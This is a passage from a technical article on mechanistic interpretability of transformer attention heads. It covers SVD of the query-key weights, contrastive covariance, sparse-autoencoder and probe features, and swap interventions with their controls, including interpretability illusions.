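$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1.$$

The inverse matrices correct for overlap with other features. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, no correction is needed, and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise, SVD returns a good direction for *detecting* the feature, which may differ from the direction in which the model stores it.

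With several pairs of features, the match also requires the features to be nearly perpendicular. In the toy network, training pushed them apart, because overlapping features were harder to reconstruct. The researchers had also given every pair a different strength. If two pairs were equally strong, their singular values would be equal and SVD could return any rotation of the two.

It is unclear how well real models meet these conditions. The guarantee of approximate alignment holds only if a measure of unevenness is below 0.5, and Franco and colleagues estimate it at 10 to 55 in GPT-2, depending on the layer. In their toy experiments, however, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even with unevenness close to the top of that range. But a similarity of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, so a description of the singular vector could still miss much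 of the feature.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the researchers tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of a head's preference for one token, as they should if the pairs match features. To measure that preference, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then split the difference into terms.

In the heads of Pythia-160M that handle sentences with two names, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the total was much less concentrated in a few terms, so the directions matter. But the count somewhat understates how many terms contribute, because it ignores terms that cancel. For example, the terms 3, 2, −2 and −1 add up to 2, which the first term alone exceeds.

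The largest terms often came from pairs of singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values. SVD may therefore find useful pairs but rank them badly, and a researcher who keeps only the few with the largest singular values could discard the ones that determine where the head attends.

### Adding the data back

One way to improve the ranking is to measure how much real tokens vary along each direction. *SVD-Attention* scores each pair by

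$$\sigma_m \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x \cdot u_m)\,\mathrm{Var}(x \cdot v_m)},$$

where the variances come from a small sample of text. This corrects for features that are large in the hidden states but have small weights.

The choice of ranking can make a large difference. In four middle layers of RoBERTa-base, a model for answering questions about a passage, the researchers kept the pairs with the best scores and removed the rest. On news articles, the trimmed model scored 59.77 out of 100, while the full model scored 70.81. Ranking by singular value alone gave 20.73, even though it kept about ten more pairs per head. In an image classifier, the two rankings differed by less than one point.

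The paper also chose pairs using one dataset and tested them on another. Trimming in the last four layers lowered accuracy by 0.16 points on the encyclopedia questions that supplied the variances, and by 1.70 points when the same model answered questions about news. The second loss is about ten times larger but still small. These figures don't measure the trimmed model's faithfulness.

The formula gives a pair no importance if all the queries have the same value along $u_m$, even though such a pair, like a mean query, can direct every query towards the same kind of key. In the invented head, where both features vary equally in the hidden states, the scores are again 25 and 1.

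### Describing the pairs automatically

The pairs still need descriptions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses a language model to describe the three strongest pairs of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. The procedure collects text that produces large values along a direction, prompts the language model for a description, and checks whether the description predicts which other passages produce large values.

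In one layer-11 head, the second pair links festivals in the attending token to months, holidays and seasonal events in the earlier one. In an example sentence, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting this pair's singular value to zero weakened that attention. The same head's first pair seems to involve places, so a single name such as "holiday head" would be misleading.

Many of the descriptions predicted new passages almost perfectly, but according to the paper, this should not be treated as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Many other singular vectors had a score of zero, perhaps because they respond to something more abstract than particular words. The intervention on the holiday pair is better evidence of meaningful directions, although the pair was hand-picked.

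Singular vectors can also describe a head's value and output weights, which determine what the head copies. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed these weights in CLIP, a model that links images with text, and matched each singular vector to a few phrases. One vector matched winter clothing and bare trees, and another matched shades of red. These descriptions do not show where a head attends.

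### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Strong features can hide weak ones in an SVD of the weights as well as in one of the data. Lee and colleagues remove the strong ones by subtraction. Their *contrastive covariance* method compares keys that match a query on one feature with keys that don't:

1. Choose a feature, such as the category of a word, and collect queries that look for some value of it.
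2. For each query, take a *matched* key $k^+$, which has that value, and a *mismatched* key $k^-$, which has another. In all other respects, the two should be alike on average.
3. Multiply the query by each key to get the matrices $q\,k^{+\top}$ and $q\,k^{-\top}$, and average each over the sample.
4. Subtract the second average from the first:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\top}\big].$$

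5. Apply SVD to $\Delta C$. The left singular vectors are directions in the queries, and the right ones are directions in the keys.
6. Keep the fewest components that account for 99% of the squared singular values. Their number is the feature's estimated *rank*.

This works well on the invented head. To isolate the second coordinate, we choose matched keys that share the query's second coordinate and mismatched keys that have the opposite one, and give both the same first coordinate. The first coordinates cancel, which leaves

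$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

SVD now returns only the weak direction, and it would do the same if the first coordinate were ±50.

With this method, someone has to think of the feature first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest looking for a method that needs no human supervision. The drawback is serious for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where the important feature may be one nobody has considered.

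Rescaling the head with a matrix $A$ turns $\Delta C$ into $A^\top \Delta C\, A^{-\top}$, which has the same exact rank but can have different singular values, so the 99% rule might give a different number of components. A large singular value also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the scores. The average difference between matched and mismatched scores is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$, and a component adds nothing to this sum if its query direction is perpendicular to its key direction. Lee and colleagues therefore tested their directions by intervention.

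### A toy head with known features

They first tried the method on trained heads whose features they had chosen. Each input had 16 vectors that each carried a label, and one *selector* vector. Two hidden variables, each a list of numbers, determined which of the 16 vectors matched the selector. The head had to attend to that vector and report its label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and the variables had between 2 and 12.

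When the head had more dimensions than the two variables combined, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable. In one 16-dimensional head, a variable with three entries, each 1 or −1, appeared in a plot as the eight corners of a cube, with the queries and keys for each corner close together.

To test the directions, Lee and colleagues swapped parts of two keys. If $V$ holds the directions found for a feature in the keys, and $P = VV^\top$, the swap is

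$$\tilde{k}_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde{k}_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b).$$

The intervention swaps two keys' coordinates along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping along the directions for both variables moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Swapping along the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

The method stopped recovering the correct ranks when the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then stored them in overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. Two six-dimensional subspaces of an eight-dimensional head must share at least four dimensions, so swapping one variable also changes part of the other. The random comparison also becomes less useful, because swapping nearly all the dimensions of a key has a large effect whichever ones they are.

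Even in heads with enough dimensions, the features that people define may not be the ones the model uses. Lee and colleagues defined each variable as a single feature, so their method returned it as one, but the heads often treated the separate numbers within a variable as independent features.

### Categories, order and words in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B, starting with heads that find items of a requested category in a list. They built 2,000 prompts with words from categories such as fruits, animals and vehicles, and took the query at the last token. The matched keys came from words in the requested category and the mismatched keys from the other words.

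Each of five categories gave a matrix of rank 1, which suggests one direction per category. But this may mostly reflect how the comparison works. If all the prompts for one matrix ask for fruit, and the query doesn't depend on which fruit supplies the key, then

$$\Delta C = \bar{q}\,(\bar{k}^+ - \bar{k}^-)^\top,$$

where the bars denote averages. A product of two vectors has rank 1 at most, however complicated the category is. The swap is therefore more informative than the rank. When they exchanged the five category coordinates of a requested word and a word from another category, much of the attention moved, and far more than with five random directions. It didn't all move, so the head must also use something that these directions miss.

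The second test used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask where one of them is. If the question is about the jam, and the jam was the second object, a head can find the right box by *order*, attending to the second box. Alternatively, it can attend to the box associated with the word "jam", which Lee and colleagues call the *lexical* mechanism.

To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled the order of the boxes. To isolate the word, they made a copy of each prompt with a different object in the same box and asked about the new object. For both comparisons, they used heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The table combines these results with those for the category heads.

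| Feature | Usual rank | Effect of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each, 5 in total | Moved much of the attention |
| Order | 2 or 3 | Moved some |
| Word | 9 or 10 | Moved some |
| Order and word together | | Moved most |

The ranks for order and word levelled off as the number of objects in the prompts grew, so the ranks don't simply reflect that number. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect in the box experiment.

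The first few components of ordinary PCA on the same keys and queries clearly showed the order of the boxes, but they didn't reveal where the head encoded the words. The assumption that heads rely on high-variance directions therefore worked for order but was a poor guide to the lexical feature.

The same directions can show how much of a score they explain. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder:

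$$q \cdot k_j = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j.$$

In the example sentence, the word part contributed more to the score than the order part, although this may be because it had more directions. The order part also favoured one of the wrong boxes, a mistake that might not have been visible after softmax. Some of the score remained unexplained. If the two sets of directions overlap, the split also depends on which set the researcher removes first.

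### Features learned in advance

Another group of methods starts with features that researchers have already found in the hidden states. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to write each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. If the attending token has features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the earlier token has features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$, the score is approximately

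$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_n.$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention score. Unlike singular vectors, the features don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than the head has dimensions. The disadvantage is the number of terms. If each token has 50 active features, a single score has 2,500 terms.

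Lee and colleagues place two recent papers in this group. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, both look for features of the attending and earlier tokens that align in a head. Researchers don't have to specify a feature for each comparison, but the learned list has to contain the right features, which is not guaranteed. Gentile and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different lists.

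Researchers can also find the features with probes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee's team trained probes for the number of characters so far and for the line width, and showed that the two features interact through the keys and queries. This interaction explains how the model compares the two quantities, which a label for either feature alone would not explain.

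### Controls for a swap

All these methods produce directions that a researcher can test by swapping coordinates between tokens. Suppose the invented head has the query (5, 1) and the keys (5, 1) and (5, −1), which get 88% and 12% of the attention. Swapping the keys' second coordinates reverses the percentages, but swapping their first coordinates changes nothing because both are 5. A swap can therefore show a feature's effect only if the two tokens differ in that feature.

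Several controls make the result easier to interpret:

- **Random directions.** Swap the same number of random directions, many times. Report the spread of the results as well as the average, since large effects in opposite directions can cancel.
- **The complete keys.** Exchange the two keys entirely. This shows how much of the head's preference depends on the keys at all.
- **Held-out inputs.** Test on prompts that played no part in finding the directions. Lee and colleagues tested the order directions on questions about objects they hadn't asked about before.
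- **The model's answer.** Run the rest of the model if the explanation is supposed to cover its behaviour. A change in one head's attention may have no effect on the answer.

Held-out inputs should also include some that differ systematically from the originals, such as the prompts with altered labels in the Chinchilla study. New questions about objects in boxes can show that the directions don't depend on particular objects, but not that the head uses the same directions in ordinary prose.

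### When a swap misleads

A successful swap can suggest that a head uses a feature when it doesn't. If the query in the invented head is (5, 0), the second coordinate has no effect. The keys (5, 1) and (5, −1) then both score 25, and swapping the whole keys leaves both scores unchanged. But swapping them only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns them into (4, 0) and (6, 0), with scores of 20 and 30, and almost all the attention moves to the second key.

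The keys differ along the diagonal only because their second coordinates differ, and the head ignores that coordinate. But swapping the keys' components along the diagonal also changes their first coordinates, which were equal and which the head does use. A researcher could easily conclude that the head encodes the feature along the diagonal and attends according to it.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. They explain it for a single direction and show that it can also affect larger subspaces, including in the task with two names.

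In the example, swapping the complete keys reveals the problem, because it has a much smaller effect than the partial swap. The partial swap also produces keys unlike any that the head normally computes. The problem may be harder to spot in real cases, since a partial swap nearly always creates a somewhat unusual vector.

The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for directions that make the swap succeed. Mueller and colleagues describe a common method for doing this, *distributed alignment search*, which trains perpendicular directions until swapping them produces the answer that a hypothesis predicts. If the query in the invented head were (5, 1), a search for the direction that moves the most attention would find one near the diagonal. Swapping the second coordinate alone reverses a score difference of 2, whereas a swap near the diagonal produces a difference of about 10 in favour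 of the other key.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented that method, dispute this criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A test based on it could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

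The arithmetic above shows that a swap can mislead. It would be more useful to know how often this happens when researchers choose and test directions carefully. Directions from the weights or from contrastive covariance are probably less likely to mislead, because neither method selects them for the size of the swap's effect. But such a direction can still combine a feature the head ignores with one it uses.

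Merullo and colleagues checked their inhibition signals for this problem. Swapping the signals between sentences removed 97.5% of the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and the model gave the other name 35% of the time. The same two figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction trained for the task. A misleading swap can also have a large effect, so the size of the effect doesn't rule out an illusion. It is more reassuring that Merullo and colleagues had picked the components from the weights, and that removing one from a head usually weakened the behaviour. Removing a component doesn't bring in values from another sentence, so it avoids the problem that the diagonal swap creates.
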